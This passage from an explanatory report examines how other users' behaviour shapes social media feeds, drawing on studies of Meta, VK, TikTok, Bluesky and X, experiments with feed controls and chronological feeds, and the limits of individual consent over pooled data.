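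Friends alone account for much less. PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta* reports that a US federal court, ruling in that case, found that by 2025 people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. Meta gave lower figures in an appeal brief in August 2026, putting friends' posts at under 15% of the Facebook feed and 5% of Instagram's, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta tells the appeals court the FTC's monopoly case fails* (2026). Meta had a legal interest in low figures because the case depended on whether its apps were still mainly for sharing with friends and family.

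The trend is clear enough, although the numbers don't form a single series because some count views and others count time. The categories also overlap. For example, a friend may post in a group that the user has joined. The companion guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that Meta assigns such a post to the first category that fits, starting with recommended content. A different order would change the friends' share even if people saw the same posts.

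Users may still depend on other people at least as much now that strangers' posts have replaced friends' posts. Ana can unfollow a friend, but not the strangers whose viewing habits helped to select a video for her.

### Likes one and two steps away

Friends can also affect a feed without posting anything. VKontakte (VK), a large Russian social network, may show users posts that their friends have liked or commented on. In *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026) examined whether likes from a user's friends, and from those friends' friends, predict the user's own likes.

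Researchers mapped friendships among VK users in Tomsk Oblast, a region of Siberia, in August and September 2025, and tracked likes on 308 posts by local news outlets. The connected network they analysed had 293,410 people, who gave these posts 19,599 likes. Pairing every user with every post gives about 90 million observations, of which roughly one in 4,600 is a like.

Users with one friend who had already liked a post were about four times as likely to like it as users with none. Even when no friend had liked it, the probability of a user liking it rose with the number of friends of friends who had. Likes from people three or more steps away made no clear additional difference.

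The best single predictor of whether a user liked a post was concentration, the largest number of likers among the friends of any one of the user's friends. Suppose six friends of Ana's friend Ben have liked a post, and none of Ana's other friends has as many friends who liked it. Ana's value is then 6, whether or not Ben liked the post. Each additional liker raised the odds of a like by about 9%, with the other measures held constant, so a user with a value of 10 had a little over twice the odds of a user at 0. These network measures left most of the variation in likes unexplained.

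VK's ranking may produce this pattern by showing Ana posts that are popular among her friends' friends. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov call this explanation conjectural because they could not see users' feeds or VK's ranking rules. Alternatively, Ana may share an interest in local news with the people around Ben. Or the post may be popular everywhere, in which case VK might show it more widely and it would have more likers at every distance from Ana.

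In the study, a plain count of likers two steps away predicts worse than the concentration measure, whereas it should predict better if popularity explained the result. This weakens the popularity objection but does not rule it out, because a post's popularity also raises the concentration measure and the regressions did not control for each post's total likes. The study covers only one region and posts with at least 20 likes or 10 reposts. About 46% of the likes on those posts came from accounts outside the network.

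### Why contacts are not a typical sample

Even a feed that showed every post by every contact in chronological order would give a skewed picture of what people in general do. This follows from the *friendship paradox*: in any network where some people have more connections than others, people's friends have more friends, on average, than they do themselves. Suppose Ben is friends with Ana, Carla, Dev and Eli, and Dev and Eli are also friends with each other. The five have an average of two friends each. If each of them lists their friends, the people listed have an average of 2.6 friends, because Ben, who has four, is on four of the five lists.

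| Person | Number of friends | Average number of friends their friends have |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 3 |
| Eli | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average | 2 | 3.1 |

Four of the five people have fewer friends than their friends do, because Ben is on four people's lists of friends and Ana is on only one.

The effect on exposure is larger if well-connected people also post more. Suppose Ben posts ten times a day and the others once each. Ben then writes 10 of the 14 posts, or 71%. Ana and Carla each see 10 posts, Dev and Eli each see 11, and Ben sees 4, for a total of 46 views. Ben's posts receive 40 of those views, or 87%, without any ranking algorithm.

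*The friendship paradox* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2020 which found that 98% of Twitter users had fewer followers than the people they followed.

Charness and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to test whether the paradox changes what people do. They placed 320 participants in networks of 20, with one to four connections each. Each participant had a target number, which was 0 for people with one connection, 10 for two, 20 for three and 30 for four. In every round, participants chose a number from 0 to 30, and they earned the most by choosing the midpoint between their target and the average choice of everyone else in the network. Well-connected people therefore had a reason to choose high numbers.

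Half the participants could see the previous choices of the whole network, and the other half only those of their direct connections. For example, if a participant's only connection has chosen 22 while the average of all the others is 12, the best choice is 6, but a participant who treats that connection as typical will choose 11.

All participants knew the structure of the network, so those with the restricted view could have corrected for it, but mostly they did not. In the first ten rounds, people with one connection chose 8.71 on average under the restricted view and 7.46 under the full view. For people with four connections, the averages were 23.09 and 21.25. Choices under the restricted view were on average 0.12 below the best response to the neighbours' numbers, but 1.09 above the best response to the whole network's numbers. The gap lasted through all 30 rounds, even though half the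 participants spent ten of those rounds in a different position.

Because Charness and colleagues assigned the two views at random, the restricted view must have caused the difference. But they also built in the link between having many connections and choosing high numbers, and the bias depends on that link. In a companion experiment with a symmetrical network of nine people, they found little bias unless participants lacked information about the network. Social media users normally lack this information too, so the laboratory result may understate the effect on them. Ranking could strengthen or weaken the effect, depending on whose posts it favours.

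### The same item in front of different crowds

To isolate a crowd's influence, a researcher has to keep the item the same and change the people around it. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in the Music Lab experiment, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They set up a music website and randomly divided its visitors into groups with access to the same songs. Visitors could see how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song, but nothing about the other groups.

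Different songs became popular in different groups. Every group had the same songs and the groups differed only by chance, so the differences in popularity must have grown out of the early downloads, which influenced later visitors. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

This is strong evidence that a crowd can make an item popular for reasons unrelated to the item, but it is not a test of a personalised feed, because everyone in a group saw the same download counts. Visitors may also have taken the counts as a sign that a song was good, whereas a feed can use popularity to determine whether people come across the song at all.

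Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, looked for a similar effect on Bluesky, a social network where anyone can publish a feed for others to subscribe to. Between February and April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts in 1,366 public feeds about every ten minutes. They then searched these lists for posts by different authors with identical text, published no more than two hours apart. They found 64,853 matched sets across 250 feeds, mostly news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings.

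In 33% of the sets, one copy made the list while another did not. The author's history in the feed was the clearest predictor of which copy did better. When a copy by a newcomer to the feed was compared with one by an author who had appeared there before, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even when the newcomer had more followers, as in 746 of these comparisons, the newcomer's copy ranked lower 74% of the time.

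Wang and Singhal estimated the size of the disadvantage by giving each position a weight of one divided by its rank. Being new to a feed was associated with a loss of 0.061 in this weight, roughly the difference between eighth place (0.125) and sixteenth (0.063). None of the 304 media and post-type features they tested, such as images or hashtags, had a detectable association with the gap.

The pattern resembles Music Lab, where early success led to more success, but Wang and Singhal did not assign anything at random and could not see how most of the feeds worked. A feed whose operator admits only approved accounts would also favour familiar authors, without any influence from a crowd. The matching does rule out the wording of the posts as the cause of the gap. A subscriber's chance of seeing one copy instead of another therefore depends on something about the author or the feed, and the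 subscriber controls neither.

### How much of a TikTok feed follows the user's own behaviour

In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) studied the histories of 347 TikTok users, who had obtained their records under EU data protection law and donated them to researchers. The main estimate uses the first 1,000 videos from each of the 220 donors who had at least that many.

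In the study, a video counted as linked to the user if it met at least one of seven conditions. For example, it might have the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or share a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end. Other conditions covered favourites and followed accounts.

A little over half the videos qualified. Because some matches occur by chance, Vombatkere and colleagues also shuffled the videos among users, and about 20% still qualified. Allowing for these chance matches, they concluded that TikTok drew on users' interests or past actions for 30% to 50% of the videos.

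The share of linked videos averaged 74% in the quarter of users with the highest shares and 31% in the quarter with the lowest. The first group liked 14% of the videos they saw, and the second liked 3%. Vombatkere and colleagues identify liking and following as the main drivers of personalisation, but this is partly circular, because likes and follows were among the criteria for counting a video as linked.

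The 30% to 50% range is less certain than it looks. In the winter of 2022–23, Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed according to preset probabilities. These accounts had no tastes, yet 31% of their videos counted as linked. Subtracting 31% instead of 20% would lower the estimate for real users to about 20%. But 31% may be too much to subtract, because some of the automated accounts liked videos and followed creators, which gave TikTok a basis for personalising their feeds.

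Trends are another problem. During a football World Cup, many users will see several football videos in a row, whatever their interests, and these can count as linked because they share hashtags. The shuffle does not fully correct for this because it mixes videos that people may have watched months apart.

The remaining 50% to 70% of videos could have explanations besides other people's behaviour. TikTok may have shown some to test whether the user had interests it did not yet know about, and chosen others by language or country. Some probably reflected the user's tastes in ways that hashtags miss. For example, somebody who watches bicycle repairs might enjoy a video about restoring clocks, though the two have no hashtag in common. Vombatkere and colleagues accept that their method may in some cases give only a lower bound on personalisation.

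The linked videos also depend partly on other people's behaviour. If Ana likes a video about pasta, her like helps explain why she gets another cooking video, but not why she gets that particular one out of the thousands available. Her behaviour and signals pooled from other users can both be necessary for the same recommendation.

### What a clean measurement would require

This overlap makes it hard even to define one person's share of influence. In the earlier film example, the service needed both Ana's and Ben's ratings to recommend film C to Ana. If a person's influence is whatever would disappear without their data, Ana and Ben are each responsible for 100% of the recommendation, and their shares add up to 200%.

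A platform could deal with this by building Ana's feed four times, once for each combination of real or replaced personal history and real or replaced behaviour by other people. It could then record how much of her actual feed appeared in each version.

| | Others' real behaviour | Others' behaviour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's real history | 100% | 25% |
| Ana's history replaced | 30% | 10% |

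In these invented figures, replacing Ana's history removes 70 points of her feed, and replacing everyone else's behaviour removes 75. Replacing both removes only 90, because much of the feed depended on both together. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each side adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Ana adds 15 points if she comes first and 70 if she comes second, so her share is 42.5 points and the others' share is 47.5. A different rule would divide the joint part differently, and we can't determine which rule is right by collecting more data.

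To fill in such a table for a real feed, researchers would need a record of the posts that appeared on Ana's screen and the pool the platform chose them from. They would also need to rerun the system, with the platform retraining its model on different data. Editing today's like counts would not fully remove other people's influence, because the model has already learned from their past behaviour. If the feed is partly random, two versions built from identical inputs will differ somewhat, so researchers would first have to measure that difference to avoid attributing it to anyone's behaviour.

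They would also have to decide what to replace the real data with. A model trained on nobody's behaviour cannot make useful predictions, so the realistic option is data from a different crowd, such as users in another country or the same users a year earlier. Ana's measured share would depend on that choice. If the replacement crowd behaved almost exactly like the real one, other people would appear to have hardly any influence.

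Rebuilding a feed once also leaves out later effects. If a changed feed leads Ana to repost different things, her friends see different posts, and their reactions alter her later feeds. When one person's treatment in an experiment affects other people's outcomes, researchers call it *interference*. To measure it, they would have to assign whole clusters of connected users to different conditions and follow them over time.

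Some researchers have carried out parts of this programme. For instance, Sharma and colleagues measured instability, meaning how much one user's ratings can change another's recommendations, but they did so in models trained on rating datasets, not in a live feed.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) attempts this separation with a model of how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model estimates whose posts each user saw, based on how often those accounts posted and what similar users had retweeted. The other estimates the chance that the user retweeted a post after seeing it. In 54 of 55 monthly comparisons, the model described users' retweets better than simply repeating the previous month's retweets did. The exception was March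 2020, when the COVID-19 outbreak disrupted normal patterns.

The fitted model suggests that exposure depended mostly on a user's own history and on the users most similar to them. Accounts that posted twice as much got more exposure, but less than twice as much. Pisani and colleagues had to infer this from retweets because they had no record of what appeared on users' screens. Ten retweets could mean that a user saw 100 posts and had a 10% chance of retweeting each, or saw 20 and had a 50% chance. The model also uses a single number to control how closely exposure follows both the user's own history and that of the most similar users, so even a perfect fit would not separate the user's influence from that of similar users.

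## What happens when people use feed controls or turn ranking off

The reachability calculations show what a well-informed user could do to a feed, but researchers have to test real controls to find out what happens in practice. Users can react to individual posts, block words, describe the topics they want, or replace the ranked feed with a chronological one. Experiments have tested most of these controls, nearly always by changing the behaviour or settings of a few accounts while everyone else carried on as before.

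### Skipping and "Not Interested" on TikTok

The effect of a button on one person's feed is hard to test because nobody knows what the feed would have shown if the person hadn't pressed it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, addressed this problem by cloning accounts. They ran automated accounts in TikTok's mobile app, recorded the data the app sent about what each account had watched, and resent that data on behalf of new accounts. The clones started with identical histories and could behave differently from then on. In a check, four clones received about as many cooking videos as the original account, and far more than accounts with no history.

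The main experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting, with five runs for each topic and three phases of 200 videos in each run. In the first phase, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then went through its "For You" feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the others within two seconds. TikTok responded quickly, with cooking and betting each reaching 44.5% of the feed and fitness reaching 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each.

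In the second phase, some clones skipped videos on the topic, while others watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Kaplan and colleagues first tested this with cooking alone, using two accounts for each behaviour. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. The last figure did not differ significantly from that for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The button may be more effective than this suggests, because the accounts that used it watched each video before rejecting it, and TikTok treats watching as a sign of interest.

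In ten of the full experiment's 15 runs, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, the two worked about equally well.

In the third phase, some accounts resumed watching videos on the topic while their counterparts kept skipping them or pressing the button. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that had resumed watching received significantly more of these videos than its counterpart.

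| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Someone who has rediscovered cooking would want the feed to show it again, but a relapse is more worrying for someone who is trying to stop gambling and watches a few betting clips in a weak moment. The button protects that person better than skipping does, but not completely. The table may miss small relapses, because the researchers counted only differences that passed a strict statistical test.

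The accounts were more persistent than most people would be. They rejected every video they recognised as on the topic, while a human user might tire of doing so or never find the button, which TikTok places in the share menu or behind a long press. But the accounts had no other interests to replace the unwanted one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore accept that users who say the button doesn't work for them may be right, since a statistically clear change can still be smaller than a person expected.

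The audit ran clones of the same account at the same time, so any change in what other TikTok users were watching should have affected all the clones alike. This makes it reasonable to attribute differences between clones to their own behaviour, but it also means the audit could not measure how much other users' behaviour shaped each feed. The cooking videos that reached accounts with no interest in cooking probably reflect what is popular on TikTok, though the audit could not check this.

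Results like these can also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated older experiments after more than three years and found significant changes. Watching a video for longer now had the strongest effect on the feed, whereas an earlier audit had found that following an account did. Choosing a different measure of personalisation could also reverse a finding. The results are not directly comparable with those of Kaplan and colleagues, whose accounts used the TikTok app, because Mosnar and colleagues used the website. Even so, the percentages above are best read as a snapshot of one version of TikTok.

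### Removing posts or changing predictions

Meta's *User Control*, a guide to the settings on Facebook, Instagram and Threads that the company updated in March 2026, describes two controls that can clear a topic such as cooking videos from a feed. "Hidden Words" hides suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain words the user has listed, while "Not interested" sends feedback to the recommendation system, which takes it into account when choosing later posts.

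The first setting is a filter. If it removes 20 of the 100 posts Ana was about to see, the next 20 in the ranking replace them, but the system's predictions for the remaining posts don't change. Feedback changes the record the system uses to predict Ana's behaviour, so it can also change the ranking of posts that contain none of the words she might have listed.

In the earlier film example, Ana's user vector was (2, 0.5), which gave film C a predicted rating of 4.5 and film D a predicted rating of 2. If she filters out film C, the service recommends D, still with a prediction of 2. If she instead watches C and gives it one star, her user vector moves and the prediction for D changes too. In neither case does she undo what the service has learned from the 10,000 other people who rated film C. To change what the system has learned from others, many people would have to behave differently, or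 the platform would have to retrain the system on different data. (Users can also try to bring about such a change together, by coordinating how they use the controls.)

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that most of the available tools restrict or moderate the content that a platform would normally serve. It also lists tools for Bluesky, such as Skyfeed and Graze, that let people build a feed from topics, keywords, authors and emotional tone.

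Changing only what appears on users' screens can still affect them. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Software on the participants' side used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and moved them up or down the feed. This changed how participants felt about the opposing party, although the researchers had no access to X's ranking system.

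### Turning ranking on and off at X

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. It does not use predictions based on signals pooled from many users, but other people still affect it through what they post and how often. EU law entitles users of the largest platforms to at least one feed option that does not rely on profiling.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning X's ranked feed on and off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users of X to either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Some people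 in each group therefore had to switch feeds, and the researchers compared them with those who kept the same feed.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both of their feeds.

| | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 13,212 | 2,781 |
| Median likes per post | 933 | 40 |
| Posts by news organisations | 11.3% | 26.7% |
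| Posts by political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Conservative posts | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| Liberal posts | 33.0% | 32.0% |

A few hugely popular posts raise the average number of likes in both feeds, so the median better describes a typical post. The median post in the ranked feed had about 23 times as many likes as the median post in the chronological feed. Users who turn ranking on therefore see far more posts that many other people have already liked. The likes may not be why those posts appear in the feed, because posts also collect likes when X shows them widely.

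Turning ranking on changed some political views. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. The switchers were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Switching did not change which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other side.

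Ranking also changed whom people followed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7% followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Turning ranking off had no comparable effect. People who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed ended up with much the same political views as people who stayed on the ranked feed, and followed much the same kinds of account. But in the smaller group that ran the browser extension at the end, those who had turned ranking off saw more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists.

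Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people follow while ranking is on, which still supply posts after it is turned off. Suppose the ranked feed shows Ana a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows the activist. If she later turns ranking off, she will still see the activist's posts, because a chronological feed shows the accounts she follows. To test this explanation, the researchers examined what participants' chronological feeds contained, whichever feed they were using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who spent seven weeks with ranking had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who did not.

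The claim that turning ranking off fails to reverse its effect rests on comparing two groups, not on turning ranking on and then off again for the same people. The researchers did not randomise which feed people were using at the start, and those on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. People who choose a chronological feed may simply react differently to ranked posts. Within each group, however, the researchers randomly assigned who switched, so the finding about turning ranking on is reliable for the kind of people who had it off.

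The effects are modest and imprecise. The 4.7-point change in policy priorities, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably. X has since rewritten its ranking code, so the feed may no longer have the political tilt it had in 2023.

### The 2020 trial on Facebook and Instagram

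An earlier and better-known experiment tested only turning ranking off. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election. They moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months.

People whose feeds became chronological spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that Facebook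 users with chronological feeds became less likely to like political posts or mention candidates, but no less likely to sign petitions or attend rallies.

Ranking did change opinions in the X experiment, but the Meta trial corresponds only to the half of that experiment in which people who were used to ranking gave it up, and there the two agree. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the Facebook and Instagram users, too, may have kept following accounts that the ranking had introduced them to. Nobody has tested this on Meta's platforms by turning ranking on for people who had lived without it, and differences between the platforms could also matter. Facebook also made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, which complicates the comparison with ordinary ranking.

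Both trials suggest that a chronological feed would noticeably change what Ana sees. But they give her little reason to expect that using one for a few weeks or months would undo any effect years of ranking have had on her opinions or the accounts she follows.

### When only one person opts out

If Ana turns ranking off, her feed becomes chronological, but ranking still affects what appears in it because Ben and everyone else she follows still use ranked feeds. Ben reposts posts that he saw because of ranking, and those reposts appear in Ana's feed. The people she follows also still write for an audience that mostly sees ranked posts.

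This is the interference described earlier. Write Y(a, b) for some result that matters to Ana, such as how many posts she finds worthwhile, where a is her own setting and b is everyone else's. The trials estimate

Y(off, on) − Y(on, on)

because almost everyone outside the experiment kept ranking. To predict what would happen if a platform abolished ranking, researchers would need

Y(off, off) − Y(on, on)

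and no trial that switches a few thousand people among many millions can supply the term Y(off, off).

Turning ranking off for a few users could have very different effects from never having had ranking at all. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), the blogger squidgetx, who used to work at a social media company, recalls an internal report on an experiment in which the company turned ranking off for a small share of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, which the report treated as proof that ranking was good for them. The blogger objects that ranking lets people post mediocre material in bulk with no downside, because the algorithm picks out the best of it. Anyone who turns ranking off alone sees all of that material, but much of it might not exist if ranking had never existed.

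Suppose Ana follows 100 accounts and reads 50 posts a day. Each account publishes one good post and nine poor ones a day, and ranking picks out the good ones perfectly.

| Situation | Good posts among the 50 Ana reads |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses ranking | 50 |
| Only Ana turns it off | 5 |
| Everyone turns it off, and each account cuts back to one poor post | 25 |
| Everyone turns it off, and each account increases to 19 poor posts | 2.5 |

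In a trial, Ana would see 45 fewer good posts a day with ranking turned off. If everyone turned it off and accounts posted less for fear of annoying their followers, as the blogger expects, she would lose only 25. But a chronological feed also rewards frequent posting, since the newest post is always at the top. In the earlier example of the friendship paradox, Ben's ten posts a day gave him 87% of all views without any ranking. If accounts responded by posting more, Ana would lose more than 45. The trials could therefore either overestimate or underestimate the loss, and their results don't show which.

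Commentators raised the same problem with the Meta study. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that Facebook's pool of posts works well only in combination with ranking, citing a bug that showed people every post made to any Page they followed. In the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, the political scientist Kevin Munger notes that even an experiment this large could not vary the platform's history or its effects on the people who produce content. On this view, the lack of change in attitudes is not evidence that Facebook had no effect on politics.

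Switching off ranking for a whole country, or for whole clusters of connected users, would capture more of these reactions. Even then, accounts with an international audience would have little reason to change how they post for one country, and habits formed over ten years might take longer than a trial to fade. For an individual deciding about her own feed, however, the existing trials measure the relevant effect. Ana can change only her own setting, so her outcome would be Y(off, on), with her ranking off and everyone else's on.

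### Asking for topics in plain language

Users can press a button to show that they dislike a post, but the button doesn't let them explain why. Since late 2025, platforms have begun to let people describe their preferences in words. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced "Your Algorithm", a tool for Reels, the app's short videos. It shows users an AI-generated summary of their inferred interests and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram extended the tool to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, and it now labels some recommended posts with the topic that led to them, such as "From Running".

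The announcement includes no data on how well the tool works, and there is little independent evidence. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who changed a few topics was surprised at how quickly the recommendations seemed to adjust, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. The tool doesn't let users ask for fewer ads.

Researchers have studied such controls more closely in their own prototypes. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a version of Bluesky in which users can write a request in ordinary language. A language model turns the request into proposed rules, such as excluding a keyword or moving posts on a topic higher. The user accepts or rejects each rule, and a fixed formula then sorts the posts by how recent they are and how well they match the rules. The language model tags posts by topic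 but does not score them.

Seven people tried an early version that had keyword and author rules but no plain-language requests. One wanted less politics, could not find keywords that covered it, and settled for lowering the priority of certain authors. Ten people then compared three versions of a fuller system. The simplest version had only buttons for choosing sources and reacting to posts. Using it, eight of the ten reacted to at least one post for a reason other than its topic. One participant liked announcements of new academic papers, but the system inferred an interest in neuroscience and cognition. Another rejected a post because its source did not seem credible, but the button could not record that reason.

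The richer versions let people name more of these reasons, and some participants found a simpler version more tiring. Trust depended more on whether participants could see a rule take effect and fix it if it went wrong. The studies were short sessions with small groups, so they are better evidence of how people understand such controls than of whether people would keep using them.

In this prototype, the final ranking uses no pooled signals, so other people's likes affect the order of Ana's posts only if she chooses a source that relies on them. This can happen because users can select existing Bluesky feeds as sources, and the people who run those feeds may rank posts however they like. The drawback is that a formula based only on Ana's rules cannot find the clock-restoration video she would have enjoyed but never thought to ask for.

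*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that, by contrast, keeps the platform's recommender. Users list topics under "See More" or "Avoid". If fewer than 6% of the videos over the previous 48 hours match a wanted topic, the extension searches for suitable videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab to signal interest to YouTube. If YouTube is slow to respond, the extension inserts matching videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos on unwanted topics before they appear. The researchers added these direct changes partly because earlier work had found that negative feedback has limited effect on YouTube.

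In a ten-day trial, eight people used the full system and seven used a simpler version. The simpler version simulated interest in a topic only once, when the user added it, and after that the user had to ask for more. With the full system, 49.3% of videos were on topics people wanted to see, compared with 20.3% with the simpler version. The difference for unwanted topics was not significant, which is unsurprising because both versions automatically removed videos on those topics. The comparison is therefore not a good test of how well the removal worked.

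Much of the gain came from the full system running more simulations, an average of 21.5 per person against 5.9 in the other group. Members of that group asked for fewer than two each on average, and one forgot that the tool existed. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the groups were so small, and most participants were young people recruited through personal contacts. It is also hard to tell how much YouTube itself changed, because the extension inserted 107 videos directly, about 13 per person over up to two and a half hours of viewing. That is probably too few to account for the whole difference.

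The method automates what Ana had to do when she praised film B to reach film D. The software simulates watching and liking videos so that the recommender matches the user to different learned patterns, but those patterns still come from other people. If a tool like this became popular, its simulated likes would also join the pooled data, and YouTube might then recommend videos to strangers based on likes that didn't reflect anyone's preferences.

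A platform can thus respond to the same typed request, such as "less politics", by removing posts from the feed, adjusting its picture of the user or changing the ranking formula. Instagram says that recommendations will adapt but does not explain which of these it does. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people tune their feeds in plain language, so that feeds reflect their conscious goals as well as their habits. It proposes this alongside controls for whole communities, such as feeds that a group designs together and a daily vote on what to prioritise. It makes sense to combine the two, because an individual request, however well the system understands it, changes one person's feed but not the common pool of behaviour.

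### Turning a friend's influence up or down

Few controls let users adjust how much particular people affect their recommendations. Knijnenburg, O'Donovan and colleagues tested one that does in *Inspectability and Control in Social Recommenders* (2012). Their system, TasteWeights, recommended musicians to Facebook users based on what their friends liked. It weighted each friend by how much the friend's musical likes overlapped with the user's, then scored each musician by adding up the weights of the friends who liked that musician.

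Suppose Ben has a weight of 0.6, Carla 0.3 and Dev 0.2. A band that only Ben likes scores 0.6, and a band that both Carla and Dev like scores 0.5, so Ben's band comes first. If Ana decides Ben has poor taste in music and lowers his weight to 0.2, the other band moves ahead. She doesn't have to misreport her own tastes, and she can see why the order changed.

The experiment had 267 participants. Some adjusted the weights of up to ten friends, some adjusted the weights of up to ten musicians they liked, and some had no control. Separately, participants in half of the conditions saw only the list of recommendations, and the rest also saw a diagram linking each recommendation to the friends behind it.

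Both the controls and the diagram made the system easier to understand. People who understood it better felt more in control, and those who felt more in control thought better of the recommendations. The effect on the ratings people gave the recommended musicians was small. These averaged 3.384 out of five stars with control over friends, 3.267 with no control and 3.146 with control over musicians. The difference between the two kinds of control was statistically significant, but Knijnenburg and colleagues do not report a test of friend control against no control. The study is therefore weak evidence that adjusting friends' influence produces better recommendations, and stronger evidence that the controls and diagram help people understand the system.

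TasteWeights could offer this control because it used at most ten friends, all of whom the user knew, and stored a separate weight for each. A large model trained on everyone's behaviour has no separate weight for a stranger that Ana could lower. Meta's current settings include coarser controls over whose behaviour affects the feed. According to Meta, users can mute an account while still following it, choose favourites whose posts they don't want to miss, and open a tab of reels that their friends have made, liked or shared.

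## Why individual consent does not cover pooled data

When Ana and Ben open accounts, they each accept terms that let the platform record what they watch and like. Their consent is supposed to make acceptable something that would otherwise be wrong, just as inviting someone into your home means they aren't trespassing. This works less well for a feed that learns from millions of people, because the data each person agrees to share also helps the platform draw conclusions about everyone else.

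### What valid consent requires

To consent, a person needs information about what they are agreeing to, a real option to refuse, and authority over the thing itself. Ana, for example, has no authority to let a visitor into her neighbour's flat. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of individual consent and models of distributed consent*, divide the first two requirements into four criteria. The person must understand the agreement, enter it without coercion, do so knowingly and intentionally, and authorise a specific course of action. Lovato and colleagues treat authority separately and suggest that the lack of it may be the more important problem.

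People rarely understand terms of service, and clearer drafting can only partly fix this. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, a 2014 article by Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a "transparency paradox". A notice simple enough to follow leaves out details that matter, while one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated users.

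When data is pooled, what Ana's ratings reveal also depends on what other people do later, so she could not have learned it from any notice at sign-up, however well drafted. In the earlier film example, other people's ratings shifted film B, and Ana then appeared keener on action films although her own ratings had not changed.

A platform could still warn Ana in general terms that it will combine her data with other people's and revise its conclusions. Patients agree to operations without knowing every consequence, and their consent still counts. But Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that when a treatment or study is unusual or risky, medical experts and review boards must judge the risks worthwhile before anyone asks the patient to sign. They argue that the user's agreement has had to serve as the only check online.

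Refusing a platform's terms is hard because users must accept them all or leave, and leaving can mean losing touch with friends. Lovato and colleagues add that people face so many requests for consent that they agree out of habit. Suppose a platform removed these pressures and a user, Ana, refused. Her own record would stay out of the pool, but the platform would still have the patterns it had learned from everyone else. It could apply them to her using only a few facts, such as her location or the last three videos she watched.

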